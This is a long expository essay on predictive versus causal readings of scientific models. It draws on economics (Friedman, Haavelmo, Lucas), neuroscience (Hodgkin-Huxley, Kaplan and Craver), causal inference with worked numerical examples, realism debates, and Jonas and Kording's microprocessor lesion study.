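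Empirical adequacy also differs from the predictive reading of a model. It depends on which things can be observed, while the predictive reading depends on which quantities are counted as the model's outputs. Van Fraassen has no objection to believing in the lever and wheel inside the Coke machine, since anyone can see them by opening it, but someone who reads the machine's table only predictively has no opinion about them. A physiologist may read Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predictively and count the sodium current among the outputs, although nobody can see a sodium current.

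Milton Friedman defended the use of false assumptions in economics. Critics had complained that economic theory assumes firms calculate how to maximise their profits, although businessmen don't describe doing so. In a 1953 essay, Friedman answered that any useful theory leaves out nearly everything, so its assumptions are always false as descriptions. He argued that they need only be close enough for the purpose, which economists can judge only by checking the theory's predictions. For example, a botanist might predict the density of leaves around a tree by supposing that every leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get and, as *Discussion Questions on Milton Friedman* describes the theory, can move instantly from branch to branch. In a passage that the magazine Evonomics quotes, Friedman says one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player rapidly calculates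 them from the laws of mechanics. He did not think players do this, but he thought that anyone who could not reach essentially the same result some other way would not be an expert. Similarly, he expected firms whose choices fell far short of the best available to lose money and go out of business.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has compared this to advising someone who wants a used car that runs well to rely only on a road test. That would be enough if the buyer could observe every future journey, but the buyer gets one short drive, and the state of the engine is evidence about the others. A theory's assumptions can likewise be evidence about predictions that haven't been tested. A botanist who knows that leaves cannot move between branches can predict that the theory will fail if someone turns a potted tree around in August, because its leaves will not move to the sunny side. Friedman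 could reply that he only meant the theory to cover trees left where they grew, but the botanist needed to know something about leaves to draw that boundary. Commentators still disagree about whether Friedman was an instrumentalist, and parts of the essay are compatible with realism.

A forecaster can set aside all of these disputes and use one model, for one purpose, only for its predictions. This choice doesn't commit the forecaster to any general claim about language, evidence or science, and the same person may be a realist about the double helix. Finding out whether a model's parts correspond to anything takes work, and that work is wasted if people need only predictions. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gives the example of Ptolemaic astronomy, which sailors used for navigation until recently, long after astronomers had shown that it was wrong. The objection is that the user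 may not know where the model will stop working. Navigators avoided this problem because a better astronomy explained why the stars would keep their apparent motions, but many forecasters have no second theory to rely on.

### What counts as evidence

Someone who uses a model only to predict claims just that its outputs will match observations, so the evidence for that claim is the size of the model's errors on cases that nobody used to build it. Researchers commonly set aside a random part of the data, called the holdout sample, fit the model to the rest, and measure its errors on the holdout sample. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation instead. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, predict each part with a model fitted to the other nine, and average the errors.

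A model's errors on the data used to fit it are a poor guide to its errors on new data. Suppose a researcher has 50 observations and fits an equation with a constant and 49 columns of random numbers. The equation will almost certainly reproduce all 50 outcomes exactly, but it will be useless for predicting a fifty-first. Shmueli found that some researchers in ecology, finance and information systems had inferred predictive power from R², the share of the variation in the outcomes that a model accounts for in its own data. Shmueli and Otto Koppius searched 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims. Only seven of these contained models that had been properly built or tested for prediction.

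A holdout test has a margin of error. If a model gets 40 of 400 unseen cases wrong, its true error rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 13%. Researchers who try many models on the same holdout sample and keep the best will tend to underestimate its error, because part of its advantage will be luck. To estimate its error fairly, they need a further sample that they didn't use to choose the model.

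When a model is used only to predict, the plausibility of its parts does not count as evidence. A company's failure to report certain figures may help an auditor predict fraud, even if the auditor doesn't know why the figures are missing. A real cause, meanwhile, may be useless for prediction. The barrels in which a wine ages affect its quality, but as Shmueli points out, a forecaster who must predict the quality while the grapes are still on the vine cannot include them. Experiments are the best way to find causes, but for prediction a researcher may prefer untidy records from everyday conditions if people will use the model in those conditions.

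Conditions matter because a random holdout sample comes from the same records as the data used for fitting. Small errors on that sample are good evidence that the model will predict similar cases well, but much weaker evidence about different kinds of cases, which machine learning researchers call out-of-distribution. Even a large sample of trees that stayed where they grew will not show how well the leaf theory predicts what happens on a tree that someone has turned around.

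### Why the truest model need not predict best

One might expect a model that includes all the real causes to predict at least as well as one that omits some of them. This is often false when the model's numbers have to come from a limited sample. Let f(x) be the true average outcome for cases with inputs x, and let f̂(x) be the prediction of a model fitted to a random sample. If Y is the outcome of a new case with those inputs, the average squared error of the prediction, over all the samples that the researcher might have drawn, has three parts:

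E[Y − f̂(x)]² = Var(Y) + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is the noise, the variation that remains among cases with the same inputs, and no model that uses only these inputs can remove it. The next term, the squared bias, measures how far the model's average prediction across samples would be from the truth, and it is above zero when the model has the wrong form or leaves something out. The last term, the estimation variance, measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another. The three terms add up because the noise in the new case is independent of the sample.

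Someone who wants to explain an outcome tries above all to reduce bias. For prediction, only the total error matters, and Shmueli shows that leaving out a real cause can make it smaller.

Suppose that the noise variance is 1 and there are 50 observations. One of the real causes is unrelated to the other predictors, and the outcome rises by 0.1 when this cause rises by one standard deviation. Leaving this cause out of the model adds squared bias of 0.1², or 0.01. Including it means estimating its effect from the sample, which adds variance of about 1/50, or 0.02. Dropping the cause therefore reduces the expected squared error by about 0.01.

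The estimate really is that poor. Its standard error is about 0.14, which is larger than the effect, and roughly one sample in four would give it the wrong sign. With more data the balance changes:

| Observations | Squared bias from omitting the cause | Variance from estimating its effect | Model that predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | without the cause |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | without the cause |
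| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | neither |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | with the cause |

Small samples favour the less true model, and so do noisy data, weak effects, predictors that hardly vary and predictors that are strongly correlated with one another. If the cause in this example had a correlation of 0.9 with a predictor already in the model, the break-even point would rise from 100 observations to about 530, because that predictor would provide most of the cause's predictive information.

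A gain of 0.01 on a total error slightly above 1 is too small to notice in practice, but a model may have dozens of such weak causes, and the gains from omitting them add up. The example also shows why a better forecast is not evidence of a truer model. With 50 observations, the model predicts better when it omits a real cause. To learn what changing that cause would do, a researcher would need more data or an experiment.

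### Predictions about interventions

More data would eventually remove the estimation variance, but even with unlimited data, a good predictor need not be a cause. A barometer's needle, for example, helps predict storms but has no effect on the weather. Suppose that in 100 days the reading is low on 20, and storms follow on 12 of those days and on 4 of the other 80. A forecaster who announces a 60% chance of a storm after a low reading and 5% otherwise will do well on later days too. But if somebody fixes the needle at a low reading, the forecaster will announce 60% every day, while storms will still follow on only 16 days in 100. No number of tests on days when the needle moved freely could have revealed this problem. A researcher who predicts a neural network's mistakes from a pattern in its activations can face the same problem, if the pattern only accompanies whatever produces the mistakes.

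Economists met this problem early because governments consult them about policy changes. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo distinguished modelling for science from modelling for decisions by comparing astronomy with planning, and Jacob Marschak separated "meteorological" from "engineering" inference. Astronomers can forecast the planets' motion without disturbing it, while planners want to know what would happen if someone intervened.

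Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, asks the reader to imagine a series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The driver could find a very accurate relation between the pressure on the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and could use it to drive at any chosen speed. But the relation would reveal nothing about how the car works, and it might fail as soon as any working part changed. Haavelmo says that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction have much more, because they describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. He defines a relation as more autonomous the larger the share of the economy's practically conceivable structures in which it holds.

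Haavelmo also explains why ordinary data can make a fragile relation look complete. A factor has potential influence on an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome. Its factual influence in a particular data set is the extent to which its variation accounts for variation in the outcome. Oxygen has a large potential influence on the flame of a gas grill, but almost no factual influence in the records of an ordinary summer, because its level hardly changes. Holdout tests can detect only factual influence. An economist who drops every variable that does not improve the fit may therefore drop the one that would have explained why the relation later broke down.

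One of Haavelmo's examples concerns interest rates and prices. In his simplified economy, prices rise when firms invest more than people save, and this happens when banks charge less than a certain "normal" rate of interest. Raising the rate above normal makes prices fall. Suppose, though, that for some years the banks protect their reserves by raising the rate whenever investment exceeds saving. If I is investment, S is saving, and k and c are positive constants, then

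- rate of change of prices = k(I − S)
- rate of change of interest = c(I − S)

and so prices change k/c times as fast as interest. While the banks keep to this policy, the records will show the two rising and falling together, and an economist can forecast one from the other without error. A government that relied on the same relation to fight inflation would cut interest rates, and inflation would get worse. The relation depends on the banks' habit, and the government's decision replaces the habit.

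Haavelmo did not think economists could find the autonomous relations by analysing the records more cleverly. Another economy might produce an equation of the same form that did survive a change of policy, just as rival causal graphs can fit the same data equally well. Telling the two economies apart takes knowledge or hypotheses about how the economy works. He also considered autonomy a matter of degree, since someone may always find a deeper relation that holds in more circumstances.

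### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas later argued that economists should expect relations to break down when policy changes, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he accepted that the large statistical models of the time forecast well and would probably improve, but argued that the features that made them forecast well were irrelevant to judging policies. For example, when an equation had been wrong in the same direction for several periods, forecasters shifted its constant term by the average error. This kept the next forecast close, whatever had caused the drift, but did not show what a new policy would do.

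One of the cases Lucas worked out was the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the price of new equipment from their taxes. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects on the assumption that firms regard every change in taxes as permanent. But governments often introduce such a credit to revive a weak economy and then withdraw it, and firms that expect this will hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas supposed that the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one, that capital costs firms 14% a year, and that equipment loses 15% of its value a year. In his formula, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to 1 + 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 1.31. If firms thought the credit was permanent, the effect would be proportional to 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29. The temporary credit would have about 4.5 times the effect that the usual method implied. Lucas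 expected the real ratio to be somewhat smaller because firms take time to adjust.

Lucas's best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of employment and output to be high when inflation is high. Many economists had thought it meant governments could raise employment and output by accepting higher inflation. In Lucas's model, suppliers see the price of their own product rise and cannot tell how much of the rise is general inflation. If inflation is higher than they expected, they mistake part of it for stronger demand and produce more. In a made-up example, output might exceed its normal level by 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation) per cent. As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, output will be 1% above normal in years of 4% inflation and 1% below normal in years of none. An economist who tested this curve on held-out years from the same period would find that it predicted output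 well. But if a government then aims for 4% every year, suppliers will come to expect 4%, and output will return to normal with inflation still at 4%.

Lucas concluded that simulations with the existing models could in principle provide no useful information about the effects of alternative policies. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) objects that he overstated the problem. On this view, the difficulty is separating the effect of policy on the economy from the effect of the economy on policy, and statisticians have methods for doing so. One method uses an instrumental variable, which changes the policy and affects the outcome only through that change. An unexpected change in interest rates that has nothing to do with the state of the economy can serve as one. Still, Lucas expected that economists would eventually produce good estimates for policies that follow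 stable and well-understood rules. His argument seems strongest for a change from one rule to another, and weaker for a routine decision under a rule people have already adapted to.

Economists have found this argument easier to accept than to act on. After Lucas, many tried to estimate people's preferences and firms' technology directly, hoping that these would stay the same when policy changed. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, calls the record of such models "at best, mixed", because the data have yielded few stable quantities of this kind. Some economists have gone back to models that keep closer to the data and make fewer claims about causes, but these are harder to use for judging policies.

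### How much causal knowledge a decision needs

To predict the result of an intervention, one needs to know something about causes, but seldom everything. A captain deciding whether to leave harbour can rely on a barometer without knowing what causes storms. The captain must assume that staying in port protects the ship and that the decision will not affect the weather, but both assumptions are easy to believe.

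Marschak argued in 1953 that economists should learn only as much about an economy's structure as the decision at hand requires. His example was a monopolist whose product the government taxes. In a simplified version, customers buy 20 − p units at a price of p, production costs nothing, and the government charges a tax of t on each unit. The firm maximizes its profit by charging 10 + t/2, and it sells 10 − t/2 units. An official wants to forecast the revenue from the tax.

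If the tax has always been 4 and will stay at 4, the official needs no theory. The firm has sold 8 units in every period, so the revenue will again be 32. Now suppose the tax has been 2, 4 and 6 at different times, for reasons unconnected with demand, and the government is considering 5. Sales were 9, 8 and 7, and a straight line through these points gives 7.5 units and a revenue of 37.5. The official now relies on a causal claim, that changing the tax changes sales by this much, but still need not know how customers respond to prices or even that the firm is a monopolist. The official needs to know more about the mechanism only if the tax has always been 4 and the government is considering 5. Past sales are then all the same, so they contain no information about the effect of a change. The official has to learn from some other source how demand depends on price, what production costs, and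 how the firm chooses its price, but still need not know why customers want the product.

Heckman uses the idea of identifiability to make the general point that data may be sufficient to answer one question about a model but not others. An experiment can serve the same purpose as the varied tax rates. If a government gives a training course to people chosen by lot, it can estimate the average effect on their wages without knowing how the course works. But Heckman complains that many such studies lack an explicit model, which makes it hard to combine their results or apply them to untried policies. A government that plans to offer the course to everyone has to consider whether employers will still pay extra for the training once most applicants have it, which the experiment did not test.

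## Taking a model as a map of hidden causes

An official who has only seen a tax of 4 can forecast sales at a tax of 5 only with a model that correctly describes how the firm sets its price. Someone who reads a model as a map believes that it describes such processes correctly. Believing this goes well beyond trusting the model's outputs, so it needs different evidence.

### What the variables and arrows stand for

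Someone who reads a model as a map takes each variable to stand for a part of the target or a property of a part, and each arrow to stand for a fact about what would happen if someone intervened. They also take a missing arrow to mean that one variable has no direct effect on another. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, for example, the potassium conductance depends on the voltage but not on the sodium conductance. Someone who reads the equations as a map therefore expects that blocking the sodium current while holding the voltage fixed will leave the potassium current unchanged. In the 1960s physiologists found that the puffer fish poison tetrodotoxin blocks the sodium current and leaves the potassium current almost untouched. Another chemical, tetraethylammonium, does the reverse.

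If a model's equations specify amounts, the user also makes a claim about how large each change would be. Biologists often make weaker claims. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, discusses a diagram of the genes that control part of a sea urchin's early development. Eric Davidson and colleagues disrupted the genes one at a time, recorded which other genes changed their activity, and drew the arrows accordingly. An arrow means only that one gene makes some difference to another. Davidson's group thought that equations built from "and", "or" and "not" could add detail, for example that gene Z is active only when X and Y both are.

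A model can include an arrow from one thing to another if changing the first changes the second, even without a push or a transfer of energy between them. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, illustrates this with the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes certain enzymes only when it has lactose to digest. Without lactose, a repressor protein binds to the DNA and stops the cell from reading the genes for these enzymes. With lactose, a substance formed from it disables the repressor. No energy passes in any obvious way from the lactose to the enzymes, but an arrow between them is justified because adding or removing lactose changes whether the cell makes the enzymes.

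Some arrows hold in many more circumstances than others. As Woodward notes, people with more than 40 repeats of a certain DNA sequence in the Huntingtin gene develop Huntington's disease across a very wide range of environments, while many other links between genes and traits depend on conditions. This breadth is close to what Haavelmo called autonomy. A map can be correct under the tested conditions and wrong elsewhere, so its user should specify where it applies.

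A model can be read as a map of hidden causes only once its user has said what the variables stand for. In *Model-Based Theorising in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Irvine (2016) describes how Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka arrived at the same equations for predators and prey. Volterra wanted to know what caused the changes in fish and shark populations in the Adriatic. Lotka began with a general mathematical template, which doesn't map anything until its symbols are interpreted, and applied it to both chemical and biological systems.

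### Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement

A scientist can describe parts and processes in great detail without believing that the system being modelled contains them. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) gives the example of computer simulations of vision, which may reproduce some of what people see by comparing and combining symbols. The programmer need not think the visual system does the same. Philosophers call this a how-possibly model, and contrast it with a how-actually model, which describes the real components and what they do. Nobody can tell which kind a model is by inspecting it alone.

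Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model in neuroscience explains something only if it maps onto the mechanism responsible. They call this the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. It has two conditions, which Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes in full. In other words, they are:

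- The model's variables stand for the mechanism's parts, or for what those parts do, what they are like or how they are organised.
- The dependencies between the variables match causal relations between the parts.

One of the models that Kaplan and Craver examine describes people who wag both index fingers at the same rate. If the fingers begin in alternation and the person speeds up, they suddenly switch to moving in unison. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

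rate of change of φ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Alternation corresponds to φ = 180°. A small disturbance dies away if b is more than a quarter of a, and grows otherwise. If b/a falls as the person speeds up, the equation implies a sudden switch at some speed. But φ is a relation between two moving fingers, and no component of the nervous system corresponds to it. On Kaplan and Craver's view, models with variables of this kind describe or predict behaviour without explaining it.

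Kaplan has written that a model satisfies the requirement if at least one of its variables corresponds to an identifiable part of the mechanism and at least one of its dependencies corresponds to a causal relation. Kaplan and Craver add that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes.

Ross rejects both claims. Neurons with different ion channels can fire in the same general pattern, and neuroscientists study this pattern with models that leave the channels out. Richard FitzHugh pioneered such models around 1960 by reducing the number of variables in Hodgkin and Huxley's model. These models can have just two variables, one for whatever drives the voltage up and one for whatever brings it back down. Each firing traces a loop on a plot of one variable against the other. Ross argues that such a model can explain what physically different neurons have in common, which a list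 of one neuron's channels would not.

This dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Even if Ross is right, Kaplan and Craver's two conditions still describe well what someone who reads a model as a map believes. A neuroscientist could accept that the two-variable model explains the pattern of firing and still deny that any single part of the neuron corresponds to the model's second variable.

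### Changing one part at a time

If one equation in a structural causal model is replaced and the others are kept, the model's predictions will be correct only if the real mechanism can be changed in the same way. Woodward calls a system modular if it is possible in principle to change how one component behaves without necessarily changing how the others behave.

His example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block down the slope with a force that depends on its weight and the slope's angle θ, and friction resists with a force proportional to how hard the block presses on the surface. The block's acceleration is g sin θ − μg cos θ, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ measures how rough the contact is. On a 30° slope with μ = 0.3, the block accelerates at about 2.4 metres per second squared. If someone greases the slope and μ falls to 0.1, the friction changes but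 gravity does not, so one can keep the rest of the equation and calculate the new acceleration, about 4.1 metres per second squared.

Woodward takes it as a sign that a model divides a mechanism into the wrong parts if changing one supposed component always alters the rule that governs another. A similar problem arose with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid axon, which treat the opening of the sodium path and its later blocking as separate processes, each controlled by the voltage. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas put pronase, a mixture of protein-cutting enzymes, inside the axon. It abolished the blocking and left the opening nearly unchanged, as one would expect if the two were separate. But in 1977 Armstrong and Bezanilla concluded from recordings of the gating current that blocking depends on voltage mainly because it depends on opening. Altering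 the opening would therefore alter the blocking too, so a correct causal map needs an arrow from opening to blocking, which the original equations lack.

Nancy Cartwright argues, against Pearl, Woodward and others, that causation does not require modularity. Two pipes that share a flexible wall may be an example. Widening one narrows the other, but the flow of water through each still has causes. If Cartwright is right, modularity is not part of what it means for one thing to cause another. A user who predicts the effects of interventions by changing one equation at a time still has to assume that the system is modular. If a prediction fails, that assumption may be false even though every arrow on the map is real.

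### Different causes, the same correlations

Suppose researchers have measured three variables, X, Y and Z, many times without disturbing them. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.8 between X and Y, 0.8 between Y and Z, and 0.64 between X and Z. One model that fits these figures is a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z:

- Y = 0.8X + U
- Z = 0.8Y + V

U and V stand for all the other causes. They are independent of X and of each other, and each has a variance of 0.36, so Y has a variance of 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, as does Z. X affects Z only through Y, so the correlation between X and Z is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

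The reversed chain, Z → Y → X, gives the same three correlations. So does the fork X ← Y → Z, in which Y causes both of the others. If the omitted causes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the three models also give the same probability for every combination of values. They are then observationally equivalent, and no amount of data from the undisturbed system could favour one of them. Their forecasts are also the same, so someone who observes that Y is 2 should expect X and Z both to be 1.6, whichever model is true.

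The models disagree about what would happen if someone set Y to 2:

| Causal structure | Expected X | Expected Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0 | 1.6 |
| Z → Y → X | 1.6 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| X → Y and X → Z, with a hidden common cause of Y and Z | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, setting Y breaks the arrow from X to Y, so X stays at its average of 0, while Z rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In the second row, Z causes Y and Y causes X, so X rises to 1.6 and Z stays at 0.

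The last row comes from algebra that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to show how two systems of equations can imply the same correlations among the measured variables. Substituting the first equation of the original chain into the second gives Z = 0.64X + W, where W = 0.8U + V. The new system fits the same data but has no arrow from Y to Z. Y and Z are still correlated beyond what X accounts for, because U contributes to both. On a causal reading, this means something outside the model affects both Y and Z.

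Setting Y distinguishes all four structures. The average of each outcome over 25 trials would have a standard error of at most 0.2, so 0 and 1.6 would be easy to tell apart. Setting X instead would only narrow the four structures to two. If X is set to 2, the expected value of Y is 1.6 under the first and last structures and 0 under the other two, and Z does not distinguish the structures within either pair. An experiment on the wrong variable may therefore leave researchers with two maps that still fit.

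We can rule out some structures without intervening. In a collider, X → Y ← Z, two independent causes have a common effect. A collider with coefficients of 0.8 could not produce the data above, because the two causes alone would give Y a variance of 1.28. With coefficients of 0.6 it could give Y a variance of 1, but X and Z would be uncorrelated overall and correlated at about −0.56 among cases with the same value of Y. In the gas grill, for example, knowing whether the gas is flowing doesn't help us tell whether someone has pressed the igniter, but if the gas is flowing and there is no flame, nobody has pressed it. In the two chains and the fork, by contrast, X and Z are correlated overall, and the correlation disappears among cases with the same Y.

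This difference allows a researcher to identify the collider from correlations alone, but only with further assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that other structures can produce the same pattern if hidden common causes are possible. Two effects can also cancel out. Suppose X raises Z through Y, as in the chain, and also lowers it directly with a coefficient of −0.64. X and Z will then have a correlation of zero, although X affects Z by two routes. Such a balance would be extremely unlikely if the coefficients were random, but a thermostat is designed to create one. When the weather gets colder, the furnace burns more fuel and the indoor temperature hardly changes.

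Background knowledge can sometimes substitute for an experiment. If researchers know the order in which the variables take their values, they can reject any arrow that runs backwards in time. The distribution of the random variation may also help. Suppose X causes Y linearly and the other causes of Y do not follow a bell curve. If a researcher predicts Y from X, the errors will be independent of X. If the researcher predicts X from Y, the errors will usually depend on Y, even though they are uncorrelated with it. These methods can recover arrows from data collected without an experiment, but they rely on assumptions that the same data may not be able to confirm.

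### Evidence about the inside

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations gave the right speed for the nerve impulse. This was strong evidence for treating the equations as a predictive tool but, as Hodgkin and Huxley warned, not for the existence of the charged particles in their model. To support reading a model as a map of hidden causes, researchers need results that would have been different if the system's inner workings were different.

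One way to test whether part of a model corresponds to a real cause is to intervene on what it represents. In 1989 Walter Stühmer and colleagues altered the gene for a sodium channel so that one of the channel's charged segments carried fewer positive charges. The altered channels opened less sharply in response to voltage, as they should if the movement of these charges opens the channel. This experiment is more informative than blocking the whole sodium current, because it changes the part of the channel that the gating particle in the Hodgkin-Huxley model stands for.

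Researchers can also measure a part by a method that does not rely on the model. A value of n calculated from the potassium current is no evidence that n corresponds to anything, since the calculation assumes the equation that relates them. An electrical recording of the moving charges is better evidence. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in frog muscle and saw it switch on and off in sudden steps. Those channels respond to a chemical signal instead of to voltage, but physiologists could then find out whether a rising conductance in the squid axon meant that more channels were open or that each one was gradually widening.

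A successful prediction about a hidden mechanism counts for more if researchers made it before anyone had observed the result. The gating current meets this condition, since Hodgkin and Huxley looked for it some twenty years before anyone recorded it. A theory without moving charges would have been hard to reconcile with that recording.

A model that maps a system's hidden causes well may still predict the whole system's behavior poorly. In *Reduction in Real Life*, Godfrey-Smith draws on John Dupré's observation that biologists often know how a complex system does what it does without being able to calculate, from the state of its molecules, what it will do next. They understand photosynthesis well, for example, but the cell is too complicated to predict molecule by molecule. Their knowledge must still yield some predictions to be testable, but these may concern an isolated part of the system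 or unusual laboratory conditions.

### Success as an argument for belief

Many realists think that a model's predictive success can support taking it as a map of hidden causes even before anyone has examined the parts. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. If nothing like electrons existed, it would be an astonishing coincidence that theories about electrons gave so many correct results. Van Fraassen replied that scientists discard the theories that fail. This explains why the theories they now hold are successful, but not why a particular theory should go on to predict something that nobody used in choosing it.

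A famous prediction of this kind came from the wave theory of light that Augustin Fresnel submitted to a competition of the French Academy of Sciences in 1818. Siméon Poisson, a judge who believed that light consisted of particles, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. This seemed absurd, but François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot.

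Larry Laudan used theories like Fresnel's against the realists in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Fresnel took light to be a wave in the ether, a medium supposed to fill all of space, and physicists no longer believe that the ether exists. Laudan listed about a dozen once-successful theories that relied on things scientists later rejected, including caloric (a fluid of heat) and the humours of ancient medicine. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to something real, there were half a dozen successful theories whose central terms we now think do not.

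Realists usually begin by counting only theories that made precise and surprising predictions as successful, which removes the theory of humours from the list but not Fresnel's theory. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field, which plays much of the same role. Laudan objected that an old theory could then refer to almost anything that produces the right effects. The Coke machine raised the same problem, because a loose enough rule for matching parts would make nearly any map correct. Other realists keep only the part of a theory that was responsible for its success. Structural realists, for example, keep its mathematical relations and give up its account of the things that stand in those relations.

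The argument from success also has a statistical problem. Suppose that one in every hundred proposed theories is approximately true, that all of the true ones pass a certain test, and that 5% of the false ones pass as well. Out of 10,000 theories, 100 true and 495 false ones will pass, so a theory that has passed has only a 17% chance of being true. If only one false theory in a thousand passes, the chance rises to about 91%. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender argued in 2004 that nobody knows the proportion of true theories, so neither the no-miracles argument nor Laudan's list can settle the matter for science as a whole. They recommended arguing about particular cases.

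How strongly a result supports a map depends on how probable the result would have been if the map were wrong. Poisson thought the bright spot very improbable on a particle theory, so Arago's observation was good evidence that light behaves like a wave. It was poor evidence for the ether, because any theory with the same wave equations would have predicted the same spot. In the extreme case of the chains and the fork, all the structures pass any test on undisturbed data with the same probability, so such tests give no reason to prefer one over another. Laudan's examples therefore seem to count most against inferring a complete map from its outputs, and less against accepting a map whose parts have been checked separately. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether and did not find the effect they expected.

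### Hacking and the electron gun

Ian Hacking thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to theories and too little to experiments. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes a conversation with a physicist who was looking for fractions of the electron's charge on a tiny ball of niobium. To change the ball's charge, the experimenters sprayed it with electrons or positrons, which have the opposite charge. Hacking commented that "if you can spray them then they are real".

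His main example is PEGGY II, a device that physicists at Stanford built in the 1970s to produce beams of electrons that mostly spin in a chosen direction. They shone polarised laser light on a crystal of gallium arsenide, which then gave off the electrons, and they could reverse the direction of spin by changing the polarisation of the light. When they fired the beam at a target, the amount of scattering differed between the two directions of spin by about one part in ten thousand. The physicists were using electrons as a tool to learn about the weak nuclear force.

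Hacking held that experimenters who can rely on electrons in this way have the best possible reason to believe in them, but need not believe any particular theory of electrons. Members of the same team may even use incompatible models for different parts of the apparatus. They agree on modest causal facts, such as that electrons carry a certain charge and respond to a magnetic field. His argument thus supports belief in a thing and a few of its causal powers, but leaves open whether the rest of any model is correct.

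The history of chemistry shows why one should be careful even about identifying the thing being manipulated. In the 1780s Joseph Priestley heated a lead ore, or "calx", in what he called inflammable air. The air disappeared and the calx turned into lead. Priestley believed that metals consist of a calx combined with phlogiston, so he concluded that he had put phlogiston back into the calx, and that inflammable air was phlogiston. We now say that the gas was hydrogen, which removed oxygen from the calx and formed water. Priestley could produce lead this way whenever he liked, so he was certainly manipulating something, but he was wrong about what it did.

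Hacking could answer that Priestley knew only one or two effects of his supposed phlogiston, while physicists use many independent properties of electrons to design new instruments that work. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. An experimenter who turns a dial and sees a needle move has learned that the dial affects the needle. Learning what lies between them requires further experiments on the intermediate steps and some prior idea of what those steps might be.

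### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how well neuroscientists' methods could explain a system that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, versions of which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of all 3,510 transistors that act as electrically controlled switches.

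Engineers have a map of this processor at several levels. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, perhaps by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of smaller circuits that each add two binary digits. These are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the usual methods for analysing brain data would produce a similar account.

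Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation ran the first ten seconds of each game with nobody playing. Neuroscientists often study what a brain area does by seeing which abilities an animal loses when the area is damaged. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, which they also describe as removing it, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. Disabling any of the others, a little under half, made no difference.

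Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that some of those 186 transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors perform simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and have no special connection with any game. Perhaps one game uses an instruction at startup that the other two do not need, so only that game fails when a transistor involved in the instruction fails.

The individual results are still true causal claims in Woodward's sense. If someone forces one of these transistors on under the same conditions, Donkey Kong will not start. But a map drawn from these results would have thousands of transistors on one side, three games on the other, and nothing in between. The experiment recorded only whether a picture appeared, so it did not show how one transistor affects another, or which of them together make up a register or an adder. Interventions can establish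 causal arrows only between variables that a researcher has already chosen.

Disabling one part at a time can also miss real causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two children, Billy and Suzy, who throw rocks at a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. An investigator who prevents one throw at a time will find that neither makes a difference. To discover that both are causes, the investigator has to stop Billy and then see whether the window breaking depends on Suzy's throw. Any system with backup parts poses this problem, and Woodward notes a related one for gene networks, where disrupting one gene may activate another. The result also depends on the choice of intervention. A transistor that normally stays on while a game starts would pass Jonas and Kording's test even if the game could not start with it off.

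The methods that involved no intervention did no better. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen. They knew that their five example transistors had no direct connection with brightness, and the pattern probably arose because the games passed through different stages. But a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a neuron might say that the neuron represents brightness.

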